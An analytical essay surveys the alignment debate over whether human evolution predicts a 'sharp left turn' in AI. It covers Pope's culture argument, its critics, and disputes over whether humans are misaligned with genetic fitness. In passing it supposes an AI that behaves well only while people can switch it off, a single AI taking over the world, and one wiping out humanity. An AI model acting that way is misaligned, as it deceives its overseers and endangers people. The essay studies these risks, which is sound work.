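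Byrnes accepts the lifetime-learning analogy, so his disagreement with Pope and Belrose is about which reward system the AI will have. A reader of Pope's 2022 essay had asked about a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up among people. The reply conceded that it would probably learn very different values, because its reward circuitry isn't human. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes later traced much of human morality and self-image to one innate component, which he calls Approval Reward. He offered this both as a hopeful direction for alignment and as a warning to optimists, since people's ordinary decency may depend on a component that future AIs could lack. He has since treated human social drives as a possible starting point for aligning brain-like AI, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social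 drives* he still describes finding reward code that would produce good motives as an unsolved problem.

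## Pope's 2023 argument that culture explains the human jump, and the replies

The dispute over reward circuitry was about values and left the capability half of Soares's argument unanswered. Pope responded to that half on 11 April 2023 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He accepted that human abilities had risen sharply, but he thought the cause had nothing to do with the way people train AI. That autumn the essay won first prize in a contest on AI worldviews run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The prize prompted two long replies in October, from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI-safety researcher Jan Kulveit.

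### The learning that used to die

Pope thinks that what our ancestors learned was lost when they died, as it is with other animals, until they began to teach and imitate one another well enough to pass some of it on. He compares this to *knowledge distillation*, in which engineers train one neural network on the outputs of another. Children who learn from adults get better training data than those adults had at the same age.

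Brains had been learning much faster than natural selection for a very long time, but as long as each new brain began from scratch, the difference in speed didn't add up to anything. Pope tries to estimate the difference. Suppose a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and a generation lasts 20 years. One person then makes

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

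updates in the time natural selection takes for a single step. Suppose also that only 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture. That leaves about 126,000 updates per generation, so culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as the genome.

Both inputs are round guesses, and the calculation also treats one brain update as worth at least one step of natural selection. Pope thinks it is probably worth more, because he thinks the brain is probably the stronger optimizer. This is far from obvious. A step of natural selection draws on every birth and death in a species, across the whole genome, while half a second of somebody's afternoon may change almost nothing. To see how much depends on the assumption, write the ratio of the two speeds as

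$$R = 1.26 \times 10^9 \times v \times p$$

where $v$ is the worth of a brain update, measured in evolutionary steps, and $p$ is the share of learning that persists. With $p$ at Pope's value of 1/10,000, $v$ could fall to about 1/126,000 before culture and selection drew level, which is a lot of room. But if an update is worth a thousandth of a step and only a millionth of the learning persists, $R$ is already down to about 1. The share that persists should also include only what is new to the culture, and most of what a toddler learns is not. On the other side, Pope counts only one person's learning, and even a small band has many people in it.

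The formula gives a speed but not the timing. Progress jumps only if $p$ rises quickly from almost nothing, and the calculation gives no reason why it should have done so.

### Why AI training should lack this reserve

Pope thinks individual brains got better smoothly as they grew, and that this smooth improvement is what matters for forecasting AI. He attributes the human jump to a lopsided division of effort, in which billions of steps went to learners that soon died for every one that went to the genome, which outlasted them. He argues that any process with that division would jump once the learners could build on each other's work.

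Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result. OpenAI predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final run. Researchers have tried nested methods that look more like evolution. One of these, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop, but later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that inner computation.

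Developers do start each new model from scratch, which looks rather like the death of a generation. Pope's answer is that each leading model uses so much more computing power than the one before that there isn't much to save. If every model uses $g$ times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used

$$\frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \frac{1}{g^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{g-1}$$

of what the newest one uses. For $g = 10$ that is about 11 per cent. Whoever pays the electricity bill would be glad to have it back, but it is nothing like a factor of 100,000.

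For AI to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope writes, a developer would have to do all of the following:

1. Deliberately create a very obvious inner optimizer whose own objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has.
3. Let it run freely, with no supervision, limits or interventions from the outer optimizer.

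In the human case the inner optimizer is the brain's learning process, and natural selection doesn't step in when a child is learning the wrong thing. Pope thinks this would be a terrible plan even for a developer who cared only about capability, because it wastes so much. He offers a check for anyone who fears having done it by accident, which is to look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the official optimizer does. (Readers later asked whether training models to write very long chains of reasoning comes close to meeting the conditions. One answer was that developers can train on the content of the reasoning, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal perceives.)

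Byrnes answered the challenge in a comment by considering the whole field instead of a single developer. Many groups start training runs, some with objectives unrelated to human values, and some groups won't test a model thoroughly until its run is over. In this picture, the outer optimizer is the slow process by which the field copies and funds the groups that do best on benchmarks.

Pope replied that he didn't expect any developer to suddenly get 5 to 9 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing power than every earlier one. He also thought people would want an AI to be misaligned with the goal of impressing funders. Byrnes thought the figure was something of a straw man, since a new algorithm, or an AI that learns on its own, could also make one run far better than any before it. He developed that criticism further in 2025. Pope agreed that jumps from such sources were more likely,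 but his essay was about whether evolution gives a reason to expect them.

### Two ways progress could still speed up

Pope named two developments that could greatly speed up AI progress, though he thought neither would work the way the human jump did. He never claimed that AI would advance slowly.

One possibility is AI doing AI research. Each advance would then speed up the next, and progress would accelerate sharply at about the time AI systems contribute more than people do. Our ancestors had no equivalent, since they couldn't redesign their own brains. The other possibility is AI refining its own training data. An AI trying to get better at bioengineering might run experiments and analyze the results so quickly that it outpaced human scientists. This is closer to culture, because the AI learns in each round from what the previous round produced, and Pope considered it the riskier of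 the two. He thought a language model gets its values mostly from its data and hardly at all from details such as which version of gradient descent trained it.

He expected both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, since neither would suddenly release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. People would probably have time to experiment. He also expected narrower gains, because he thought human breadth came from generations of adding new subjects to what people could learn. An AI therefore shouldn't become good at everything at once without new data to match.

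Pope thought existing alignment techniques would mostly keep working, except for those that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. He compared eight techniques with eleven recent advances in capability, such as better scaling of models to their data, and expected none of the techniques to conflict catastrophically with any of the advances. He wanted people to check this by testing randomly chosen pairs.

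Mowshowitz thought that AIs doing AI research and making their own training data would closely resemble the event that Pope said would not recur. He argued that AIs improving AI training are like people working out how to teach other people, and that AIs looking for useful data are like parents and teachers preparing material for children. He also doubted that the result would be mild, because many copies of a human-level researcher, running at machine speed, could accelerate the work by orders of magnitude. Even if the automation came in stages, he expected vast superintelligence within years, whereas the industrial age had lasted centuries and the information age decades.

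Pope replied in a long comment. He rated the similarity to human culture as low for AIs contributing to AI research and moderate for AIs generating their own training data. He also objected that a fast takeoff counts as a sharp left turn only if existing alignment breaks at the same time. Mowshowitz replied that he expected any sufficiently large gain in capability to break alignment under every known technique. Soares had made the same claim in 2022, and the speed of the takeoff doesn't determine whether it is true.

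Mowshowitz somewhat weakens Pope's forecast of a milder takeoff. The forecast rests mainly on Pope's expectations about how much each kind of feedback can improve AI, and a large population of fast artificial researchers is a good reason to doubt them. But that reason doesn't depend on how human intelligence evolved, so it doesn't strengthen the evolution analogy. Data that AIs generate for their own training is a better case for Mowshowitz, because Pope himself grants that it moderately resembles the human case.

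How far an AI can improve by training on data it generates depends on whether anything can grade that data. In his comment, Pope described a loop in which developers train a model $M$ on some data, sample its outputs, and keep those that a classifier $C$ scores well. They then train a new model $M'$ on the outputs they kept, and repeat. The classifier can be another model, a person, or a program that runs the answer and checks it. The loop suits chess extremely well because the rules determine who won, and pure mathematics because a program can check a proof. But nobody has a quick way to tell which of two military strategies or scientific theories is better, and in most subjects the classifier's scores eventually diverge from real quality. Mowshowitz worried that each new model would inherit the classifier's flaws and that repeating the loop would make them worse.

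### The exploding cars

Pope concluded from his account of the human jump that if we understand the mechanism behind the jump, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development, then nobody should refer to evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustration.

He explained this with a parable. Some engineers want to build reliable cars, but so far none of their prototypes can carry as much as one strong person. Somebody warns them that more powerful models will tend to burst into flames, because cars from an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. The engineers find that "insane space clowns" run EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn practically nothing from this. They may well have to worry about fuel tanks, but a maker who studied EVO-Inc.'s wrecks might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not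 stop a tank from catching fire.

Mowshowitz disputed even the parable. He wrote that if a company had used landmines as hubcaps and still dominated the market, that would be well worth knowing before trusting any company to notice obvious dangers. Pope replied that this assumes the clowns and the other car makers share some failing, a possibility he had designed the story to exclude.

He had, but the parable is of limited use because anyone who looks at the wheel can see the landmine. The dispute is over whether culture explains the human jump as completely as the landmines explain the explosions, and the parable is no evidence either way.

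### Whether an explained case still counts as evidence

Mowshowitz also thought the general rule was far too strict, because it would exclude nearly all historical comparisons. In most of them, somebody understands the old mechanism and can point to a difference in the new case. He asked readers to imagine a past in which human abilities grew gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He wrote that it would be crazy not to hold different beliefs about AI in that world. If so, our actual past must also be evidence about AI.

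Pope's answer used probabilities. Let $E$ be the human jump, and let $G$ be the hypothesis that some general feature of optimization causes such jumps. Bayes's rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds on a hypothesis, gives

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Pope reads Soares as thinking that the human jump would have been very unlikely without $G$, which makes the last fraction large and the jump strong evidence. Pope himself thinks culture made the jump practically certain with or without $G$, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds on $G$ don't change. He considers Mowshowitz's gradual past close to impossible, and says that seeing such a world would overturn nearly all his ideas about how optimization produces abilities.

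This is a valid answer, but "no evidence" requires the fraction to be exactly 1. Someone might initially give $G$ a 20 per cent chance, be 90 per cent sure of Pope's explanation, and believe that if the explanation is wrong, the jump required $G$. The fraction is then 1/0.9, and the chance of $G$ should rise to about 22 per cent. If they were only 50 per cent sure of the explanation, it should rise to 33 per cent. So Mowshowitz is right that Pope's title overstates the case, though only slightly for a reader who is confident in the explanation.

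Mowshowitz himself partly agreed with this. He accepted that he had read Pope's rule more broadly than Pope intended. He also agreed that if the human path was bound to happen, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made it inevitable. But he thought those mechanisms were not at all obvious to most people until they had seen the result.

Pope granted that AI development and human evolution share some causes. In both, for example, a stronger optimizer that runs for longer makes more progress. This predicts that larger training runs will keep producing better AI models, as they have so far. Combined with the arrival of culture, it also predicts an enormous jump in human evolution. He thought that whatever people learn from evolution about these shared causes is either trivial or already known from AI. In another exchange, he wrote that "Evolution analogies are bad."

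Some of Mowshowitz's other objections went beyond what Pope's list was meant to cover, which was only a repeat of the human jump by the same mechanism, not every danger from AI. He asked why it should matter whether anyone creates an inner optimizer deliberately, and why it would have to be billions of times stronger when merely being stronger might be enough. These are sensible questions about how AI could go wrong, but they don't bear on that narrower claim. Mowshowitz also was not reassured by Pope's argument that ancestral and modern humans were separate training runs, since developers will keep training new systems on new data too.

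### How well anyone understands the human transition

Kulveit disputed the explanation itself, which he called somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". He argued that passing on what one has learned is so useful that ways to do it have evolved many times. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers pass on chemical signals and useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have *mirror neurons*, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do the same thing. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in parts of the monkey cortex, which seemed to Kulveit like a lot of capacity for copying a parent. He found it suspicious that an animal with that capacity would have left so large a gain unused.

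Some of his examples are weak. A reader pointed out that a dam changes a young beaver's surroundings without teaching it anything, and that imitation shows how to do something but not why it works. Pope had a more general answer, which was that the animal channels are full. Suppose a chimpanzee can pass on 50 tricks. Her daughter learns those 50 and passes on 50 in turn, and a hundred generations later the chimpanzees still know 50. If each human generation keeps the 50 and adds one more, their descendants know 150 by then. Let $a$ be the amount that culture adds in each generation, $c$ the fixed amount that teaching carries over, and $g$ the amount the genome adds. After $n$ generations,

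$$K_{\text{animal}} = gn + c \qquad\qquad K_{\text{human}} = gn + c + an$$

Teaching of the animal kind raises the line by a constant, and only accumulating culture makes it steeper.

This describes the difference between people and chimpanzees well, but it doesn't explain why $a$ was zero for so long. Kulveit thought mirror neurons could carry as much as a young monkey's brain can learn. If so, the channel was never full, and monkeys passed on no more because doing so wasn't worthwhile. Something else must then have changed to make it worthwhile. He suggested culture in a stronger sense, a second evolutionary process in which ideas take the place of genes. Once each idea was copied, on average, into more than one other person's head, ideas could spread and compete, and this process produced things such as fire, language and trade. The threshold resembles the one in the reactor that Yudkowsky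 described in 2008.

Kulveit's most extreme example is a fantasy world in which an ancestor who exactly repeats the first 128 bits of culture casts a spell and becomes 50 per cent fitter. These ancestors already have plenty of capacity for learning and teaching, and lack only that short string. He thought symbolic language might have been a little like that, and compared it to plugging modems into both ends of an old telephone line so that it carries far more data.

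If the human jump came from a growing volume of inherited data, AI developers have probably used up most of that effect, because they already train on as much data as they can get. But if it came from a small change found by chance, developers could also happen on a small change that produces a similar jump.

Pope replied that culture didn't have to be the whole explanation, since many other conditions may have been needed too, such as not living underwater. As long as the huge reserve of unused learning was necessary for the human jump, he argued, and AI has no such reserve, the human case is no reason to expect a jump from AI. The logic is sound, but it now depends heavily on the reserve being necessary, and in the spell story the reserve isn't the missing part. Kulveit also complained that Pope's idea of a "resource" was becoming more general and so harder to refute. He asked whether the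 energy stored in wood counted as one.

The dates also don't fit a single release of stored-up learning very neatly. On one commenter's timeline, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, spread out of Africa about 55,000 years ago, and took up farming only about 12,000 years ago, in six separate places. The commenter guessed that evolution was reorganizing an enlarged brain for much of that time. Another reader counted two human jumps, one when people first pulled ahead of other hominins and one with farming, and thought Pope had explained only the first.

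The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a feedback loop in which more know-how favours bigger brains and better social learners, who then accumulate more know-how. Pope's claim that the brain's architecture changed very little while culture took off may well be true of the last few thousand years, but it is harder to defend for the whole period in which people became so unlike other apes.

Kulveit's objections count against Pope's first premise, that we understand the mechanism behind the human jump. They are a reason to be nearer 50 than 90 per cent sure of the cultural explanation. They don't restore Soares's argument, because a transition that nobody understands is also a poor basis for predicting another one. Kulveit shared Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, including conclusions about sudden jumps, but he thought that if culture had any parallel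 in AI, it pointed more toward a jump than away from one.

### What a model forgets

The strongest objection to Pope's second premise, that AI development has no comparable reserve, came in a short note at the end of Kulveit's post. Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat window to check whether it retained the explanation. A person would remember, but the 2023 model lost whatever it had picked up in the conversation, much as an animal's learning is lost in Pope's account of evolution.

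A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply made a similar point about theorems. A mathematician who proves a theorem can show it to a colleague, who can use it without going through the derivation. The commenter argued that a language model trained on its own proof becomes more likely to repeat the same steps, but can't use the theorem fluently until it has seen many examples of other people using it. As evidence, the commenter cited the "reversal curse", a finding that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

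Others thought this overestimated people. Someone who memorizes flash cards in one direction often does badly in the other, and a model can use a fact in either direction when it is in the context window. They also pointed out that developers can save what a model works out by storing it for later retrieval or training on it.

That last remark supports Kulveit as much as Pope. If developers could save this learning and mostly didn't, then AI did have a reserve of unused learning, and an efficient way of keeping what every copy learns might speed up progress for roughly the reason that culture did. The size of the speedup would depend on the size of the reserve. To match Pope's figures for the human case, models would have to learn vastly more during use than in training, and many of the copies would be learning the same things. Pope doubted that AI training had any easily exploited waste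 on that scale. Kulveit thought current methods were very obviously inefficient compared with what is possible, but he didn't estimate by how much.

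## Whether modern humans count as a failure by evolution's standard

In the dispute over values, some critics accept that natural selection resembles training but deny that it failed with humans. They point to the eight billion people alive today as evidence that it succeeded.

Soares had used contraception as an example in his sharp-left-turn post, and he kept meeting people who disputed the premise behind it. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, published in October 2022, he suggested that they were conflating several claims. He hoped nobody would dispute that humans do not literally optimize for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) and regularly give some of it up for other things. His more controversial claim was that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include IGF, the future would not be particularly good.

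### Offers that people turn down

Soares argued for the milder claim with hypothetical offers. In one, a surgeon would remove your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery and install a module that calculates how to get the same evolutionary benefits, such as settling in safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that this would put off potential mates, the surgeon would also make you attractive enough to compensate. Someone maximizing inclusive genetic fitness would accept the operation. In a harsher version, you die now and something uses your atoms to spread your genes as much as possible. Soares said he would eagerly accept a similar exchange if the replacement pursued what he would value on full reflection, so fear of dying alone doesn't explain why he would refuse this one.

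He conceded that a small change to human psychology would not greatly raise a person's inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), since natural selection would probably have already made any small change that did. This is partly why his offers are so outlandish.

Sperm donation is one test of whether men want to spread their genes as widely as possible. A man who did would be eager to donate, because it takes a few hours of his time and other people raise the children. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that people who explicitly wanted inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) would be bidding their life savings for the privilege of donating. Sperm banks instead have to pay donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They add that most tyrants never even tried to use their power to have thousands of children.

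In the comments on Soares's post, Ben Pace considered the equivalent for women. Pregnancy limits a woman to about 50 children, but she has hundreds of thousands of eggs. If doctors removed them and other women carried the babies, he suspected many women could have 50 to 100 children and a few could have tens of thousands. He thought fitness maximizers would have eagerly adopted this technology. In his view, rich women would be paying poor women to stay pregnant for much of their lives, and the population might be 10 to 1,000 times larger.

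Another commenter, Shoshannah Tekofsky, disagreed that nobody lives like this. She knew people, mostly women, who based all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring. She described humans as mediocre maximizers of inclusive genetic fitness in an environment that is changing unusually fast. She added that a woman who tried Pace's scheme would face a fierce backlash, and her children might suffer for it. Rob Bensinger asked whether these parents were really maximizing fitness or only their children's happiness. He noted that richer countries have lower birth rates, so raising many poor children with few options might increase a parent's fitness. He wrote that a maximizer would find that idea tempting rather than revolting.

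Tekofsky later attributed some of the disagreement to the word "optimizer", which she was willing to apply to someone who knows the best action but is too frightened to take it. That definition is generous, because if fear reliably keeps someone from achieving a goal, there is reason to doubt that it is their only goal.

The sperm donation test is good evidence that very few people treat inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) as an overriding aim. Most men evidently don't value extra genetic children enough to accept a little inconvenience and embarrassment. A man who doesn't donate may still want descendants to some degree, but worry about what his wife would think or about the children contacting him in twenty years.

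In the same thread, Pope repeated his point that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) for selection to work on. James Payor thought they had something close to one, such as a sense of the multitude of their descendants or the power of their family. Pope replied that people do tend to value those things more than they value IGF, as his account predicts. His reply explains why people fail by evolution's standard but doesn't dispute that they do.

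### Counting copies of genes

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argued that the test measures success in the wrong way. He accused Soares of a "naive engineer fallacy", criticizing one detail of a design when only the score matters. He proposed scoring human evolution by the number of copies of the genes that define humans. On a scale where the expected score for a typical great ape species is 1, he put humans at more than 10,000. With about eight billion people alive, that implies fewer than 800,000 animals in the typical ape species. He added that the human score has probably risen faster than that of any other species in history. One reader preferred to compare total body mass, and on that measure humans come second to cattle, which people breed for food.

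On this measure, the human extinction that people fear from AI would score zero, according to Cannell. The equivalent failure for evolution would be a species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out. He argued that if this were common, archaeologists should be finding the ruins of cities built by elephants and traces of intelligent dinosaurs.

The absence of ruins from failed technological species tells us little about how often such species survive, because as far as anyone knows only one species has ever developed advanced technology. Cannell also acknowledged that a species that had failed wouldn't be around to discuss the matter.

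His other argument was that selection had given humans several motives that lead to reproduction, so that if some failed, others could still work. Many people want sex, many want children, and a few seem to consciously aim to spread their genes. If everything else failed, the genes behind that last group would become more common. He saw something similar in the old nobility's concern with bloodlines and in the command to be fruitful and multiply. He also noted that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, so contraception was not a sudden disruption to a system that had been working.

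Some readers added that the remaining problem would correct itself. One commenter put world fertility at about 2.3 children per woman, still above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and groups with few children would give way to groups with many. Another commenter replied that this takes quite a few generations. Fertility falls as countries get richer, much faster than genes can respond, and the groups that resist this decline do so mainly because of their beliefs.

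Cannell's most persistent opponent, a forum user called TekhneMakre, objected to the score itself. Selection favours genes that increase their *share* of the population's genes, and this can conflict with increasing the total number of copies. Suppose a gene gives its carriers a fraction $s$ more offspring than other members of the species have, but makes life harder for everybody as it spreads. If a share $p$ of the population carries it and the strength of the harm is $c$, the two kinds of animal multiply each generation by

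$$w_{\text{carrier}} = (1+s)(1-cp) \qquad\qquad w_{\text{other}} = 1-cp$$

Carriers and non-carriers suffer the harm equally, so it doesn't change the carriers' advantage, and they always leave $1+s$ times as many offspring as non-carriers. With made-up values of $s = 0.05$ and $c = 0.2$, the gene spreads until everyone has it. By then the population is multiplying by $1.05 \times 0.8 = 0.84$, so it shrinks by 16 per cent each generation. A gene with the opposite effects, slightly bad for its carriers and good for the species, disappears. TekhneMakre allowed that selection comes closer to favouring the total count when a species has room to grow, but said that this lasts only until the species has filled that room.

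Cannell answered that selection works on larger groups too. A gene that succeeds too well in this way may destroy the population that carries it, and organisms have evolved defences against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the organism's expense. TekhneMakre still thought that nearly all the selection that shaped humans had taken place within the species. Treating an extreme result such as the human population as the search's target all along would make misalignment impossible by definition.

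Cannell considered the dispute about measures a quibble, because humans have done well on any reasonable one. But a measure based on shares of the gene pool can't be used to judge the species as a whole. When one person's genes gain share, other people's genes lose it, so the gains and losses cancel out whether there are a million people or eight billion. Only individuals can do well or badly by that standard, and the sperm-donation test is about individuals.

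### Whether the species or the person should be judged

Cannell and TekhneMakre continued the argument in an October 2023 written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* Cannell said that the question should be judged by humanity as a whole, and that an individual's failure to reproduce is irrelevant. In many species only a tiny fraction of individuals ever breed, and selection couldn't work if all of them reproduced equally well.

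TekhneMakre thought the reason for the failure mattered, because a young fish eaten by a heron had no way to leave more offspring, while many modern people obviously could have had more children if they had tried. Cannell replied that dying early and choosing not to have children are no different from the evolutionary perspective, since both are failures of some part of the organism. That may be right as biology, but for someone worried about AI, a system that can't do what its makers intended is very different from one that can but does something else.

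Cannell and TekhneMakre discussed possible examples of people who really do maximize inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). Cannell mentioned men who donate sperm for little or no money, some of whom have committed crimes to do it. TekhneMakre accepted the most extreme donors, and mostly accepted women who freely decide to have a dozen children, but thought there were very few such people. Cannell also suggested Elon Musk, who has many children. TekhneMakre responded by asking how many sperm donations Musk could make if he actually tried.

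TekhneMakre's best argument was that the large number of humans doesn't show that people want to spread their DNA. People develop technology for many reasons, and technology makes them powerful. A powerful species will for a time have more copies of its DNA whether or not anyone cares about DNA. TekhneMakre argued that to find out what people want, one has to look at what they do when they have power to spare. TekhneMakre was revolted by the thought of a humanity made up only of copies of TekhneMakre, and hoped to end the era of multiplying DNA.

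Cannell objected to the words "for a time". He said that using them in an argument about disaster is circular, because it assumes that humanity is heading for disaster. TekhneMakre answered that the historical record already includes what people say and feel they intend.

In this dialogue, Cannell compared humanity with a whole population of AI systems, in which individual errors would mostly cancel out. He wrote that a population could be perfectly aligned even if nearly every member were almost completely misaligned. He conceded that the comparison would break down if the first AI past some threshold took over the world by itself. He likened that to a single medieval person seizing the world by magic, and estimated a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on inclusive genetic fitness (IGF). He called those odds a high chance of doom, though he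 thought the scenario unlikely.

Errors cancel out only if they point in different directions. People differ in their genes and upbringing, but a developer may run millions of copies of one trained model, all with the same faults. So a world with many AI systems might still lack the variety that Cannell's argument requires.

TekhneMakre changed position too and stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution's goals, reasoning that evolution doesn't plan and so has no goals. TekhneMakre proposed the term *selection-misaligned* for a narrower relationship, in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. Cannell still regarded evolution as an optimizer with a measurable direction. The new wording barely weakens the argument about AI, which never depended on natural selection wanting anything. Soares had already agreed in 2022 that evolution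 can't want things, but this didn't reassure him, because an AI might likewise conclude that humans were too confused to count as wanting anything in particular.

### Moths, breeders and changing targets

Kaj Sotala, whose argument Byrnes later discussed alongside Cannell's, rejected the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. In 2023 he argued that selection favours particular traits, and that the favoured traits keep changing. Birds in England once picked off dark peppered moths, then switched to pale ones when factory soot blackened the cities. The pale moths recovered when the air became cleaner. On Sotala's account, fitness is a measure of how strongly selection currently favours a trait, not the goal of selection.

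In his worked example, a breeder who likes pale moths owns 100 moths of assorted colours. Colour is controlled by one gene, which has a pale and a dark version, and every moth has two copies of it.

| Moth's two copies | Number of moths | Number that breed |
|---|---|---|
| Both pale | 36 | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 |
| Both dark | 16 | 8 |

If every moth that breeds contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600, giving them fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. The breeder chose moths for paleness, and these figures measure how strongly he selected for it. It would be odd to say he was breeding them for fitness, and Sotala pointed out that the calculation is the same if birds do the choosing.

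He then said that selection had favoured people who want sex, children, and to look after those children, along with many other things, such as making art. How much weight each desire gets depends on circumstances. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and tend to have small families, while farmers can put children to work and have large ones. Sex did not reliably lead to surviving offspring even before modern contraception. Foragers have long limited their families by infanticide, which among the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of children. Babies also die if nobody actively looks after them, so a desire for sex was never enough to leave surviving offspring. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cited, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any.

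Sotala concluded that people mostly still pursue what selection shaped them to pursue, even after an enormous growth in their abilities. He thought an AI might keep to its trained goal even more reliably, because developers could train it towards one thing the whole time, whereas selection gave humans a mixture of competing desires.

A commenter on his post accepted nearly all of these facts but still defended the analogy. The commenter argued that a breeder could pick a colour at random and then make moths of that colour reproduce, whereas in a sooty wood the surroundings determine which colour survives, so survival and reproduction are the constant element. They added that changing targets are also common in AI training. For example, a program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may benefit from a trick until the copies learn to counter it. Sotala replied that such a program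 is always rewarded for winning, while in some bacteria selection favours making a toxin at some times and not making it at others.

More importantly, the commenter said that nobody claims humans suddenly acquired new drives, only that their old ones have new results in new conditions. For most of history, people's curiosity, fear of death and concern for others did nothing to rid the world of smallpox. Then people learned how diseases work, and the same motives led them to eradicate it. Similarly, the worry is that an AI may have a strange motive from the beginning that leads it to keep people happy only while they can switch it off.

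Sotala answered by distinguishing two versions of the argument from evolution. The weak version is that what a process produces need not serve the purpose behind it, so an AI's behaviour in new conditions may drift by an unknown amount. The strong version is that human history shows the behaviour will drift until the original goal is unrecognizable. He accepted the weak version and rejected the strong one. The commenter thought the weak version was enough.

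Sotala is right that the human record doesn't support the strong version. Parents' care for their children has lasted very well, while the taste for sugar has drifted from its old purpose. An engineer can't tell from this how far an AI will drift. But another reader found a flaw in Sotala's optimism about training towards a single goal. In ancestral conditions, selecting for IGF and selecting for the particular desires that served it were the same process, and evolution had no separate way to select for IGF. Likewise, as the 2019 paper had argued, keeping an AI's target fixed doesn't determine which of the motives that fit the training data it will adopt.

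### Existence as the standard

Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) widened the standard much further. She agreed that people who cared about genetic proliferation would be using their current wealth to raise families of fifty. But she argued that natural selection in its broadest sense isn't specific to genes. It favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks at the bottoms of mountains and memorable ideas. On this view humans were selected for existing, and they are doing "staggeringly well". She thought it plausible that humanity would reach other galaxies, but she also saw a large risk that it would wreck its chances. She didn't claim that people were trying as hard as they could.

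One reply called this group selection under another name. Selection favours individuals who are driving their group to extinction, as long as their share of the remaining population grows. Another commenter was not surprised that humans have survived so well, because surviving and spreading are useful for almost any goal. This commenter would be much more hopeful about AI if success meant building one that survives and colonizes the galaxy.

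That reply is hard to rebut. By Grace's standard, an AI that wiped out humanity and filled the universe with copies of itself would also be doing extremely well. Another participant accepted something close to this, saying that building an AI successor counts for far more by evolution's standard than fathering a thousand children. Even if that is right as a theory of selection, it doesn't reassure anyone who wants humans to survive.

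A comment under Grace's post argued that past evolution cannot settle the question. Evolution up to now is exactly what one would expect if the process rewarded copies of genes in physical DNA, but also if it rewarded copies in accurate simulations, copies in any molecule that works as DNA does, or anything that persists and multiplies. These rules give the same results for every organism so far. They would give different results if people replaced their DNA with an artificial substitute or uploaded their minds to computers, which would score high under some of the rules and zero under others. The commenter thought it pointless to ask which rule expresses the true nature of natural selection. It was more useful, in the commenter's view, to ask which rule most resembles the situation of people training an AI, though none resembled it closely.

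In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares test what parents care about by imagining a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery. The treatment protects against every illness, gives a longer healthy life and leaves the personality unchanged. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would accept it once it was cheap and reliable. The number of human genomes would then fall towards zero while families carried on as before.

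Cannell's complaint about circular reasoning doesn't apply to the forecast about parents, which relies only on what parents seem to want now. He was right that an argument that AI will cause extinction can't use that prediction as a premise. The claim about parents is still a forecast, since nobody can offer the treatment, but it shows why a large population today is weak evidence about how many genomes there will be when people have more choice.

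### One family under three standards

Suppose a couple use contraception for most of their marriage, stop for a few years in their thirties, and raise two children whom they love. How well have they done by the standard of natural selection?

| Standard | Lena and Tom | A comparable result in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit desire for IGF | They fail | The AI doesn't want what its training rewarded |
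| Behaviour that maximizes IGF | They fail | The AI does some of what people want but could do far more |
| Survival of the lineage | They pass, so far | Humanity is still alive |

Parents who wanted children but never thought about copying their genes fail evolution's standard if it is applied to what people want. If a doctor offered to replace their children's DNA with something that prevented cancer, they would ask about side effects rather than the loss of their genes.

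Their behaviour falls far short of the maximum. Each child inherits half of each parent's genes, so two children carry on average only one full set from each parent. If other couples average 2.3 children and Lena and Tom's descendants all stop at two, the family's share of the population shrinks to $2/2.3$, or 87 per cent, of its former size each generation. It halves in about five generations, which Tom could have prevented by donating sperm a few times.

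Parents with two healthy children, and perhaps some grandchildren on the way, have continued their lineage. Sotala would add that selection favoured their love for their children, among other things, and that this love is working well.

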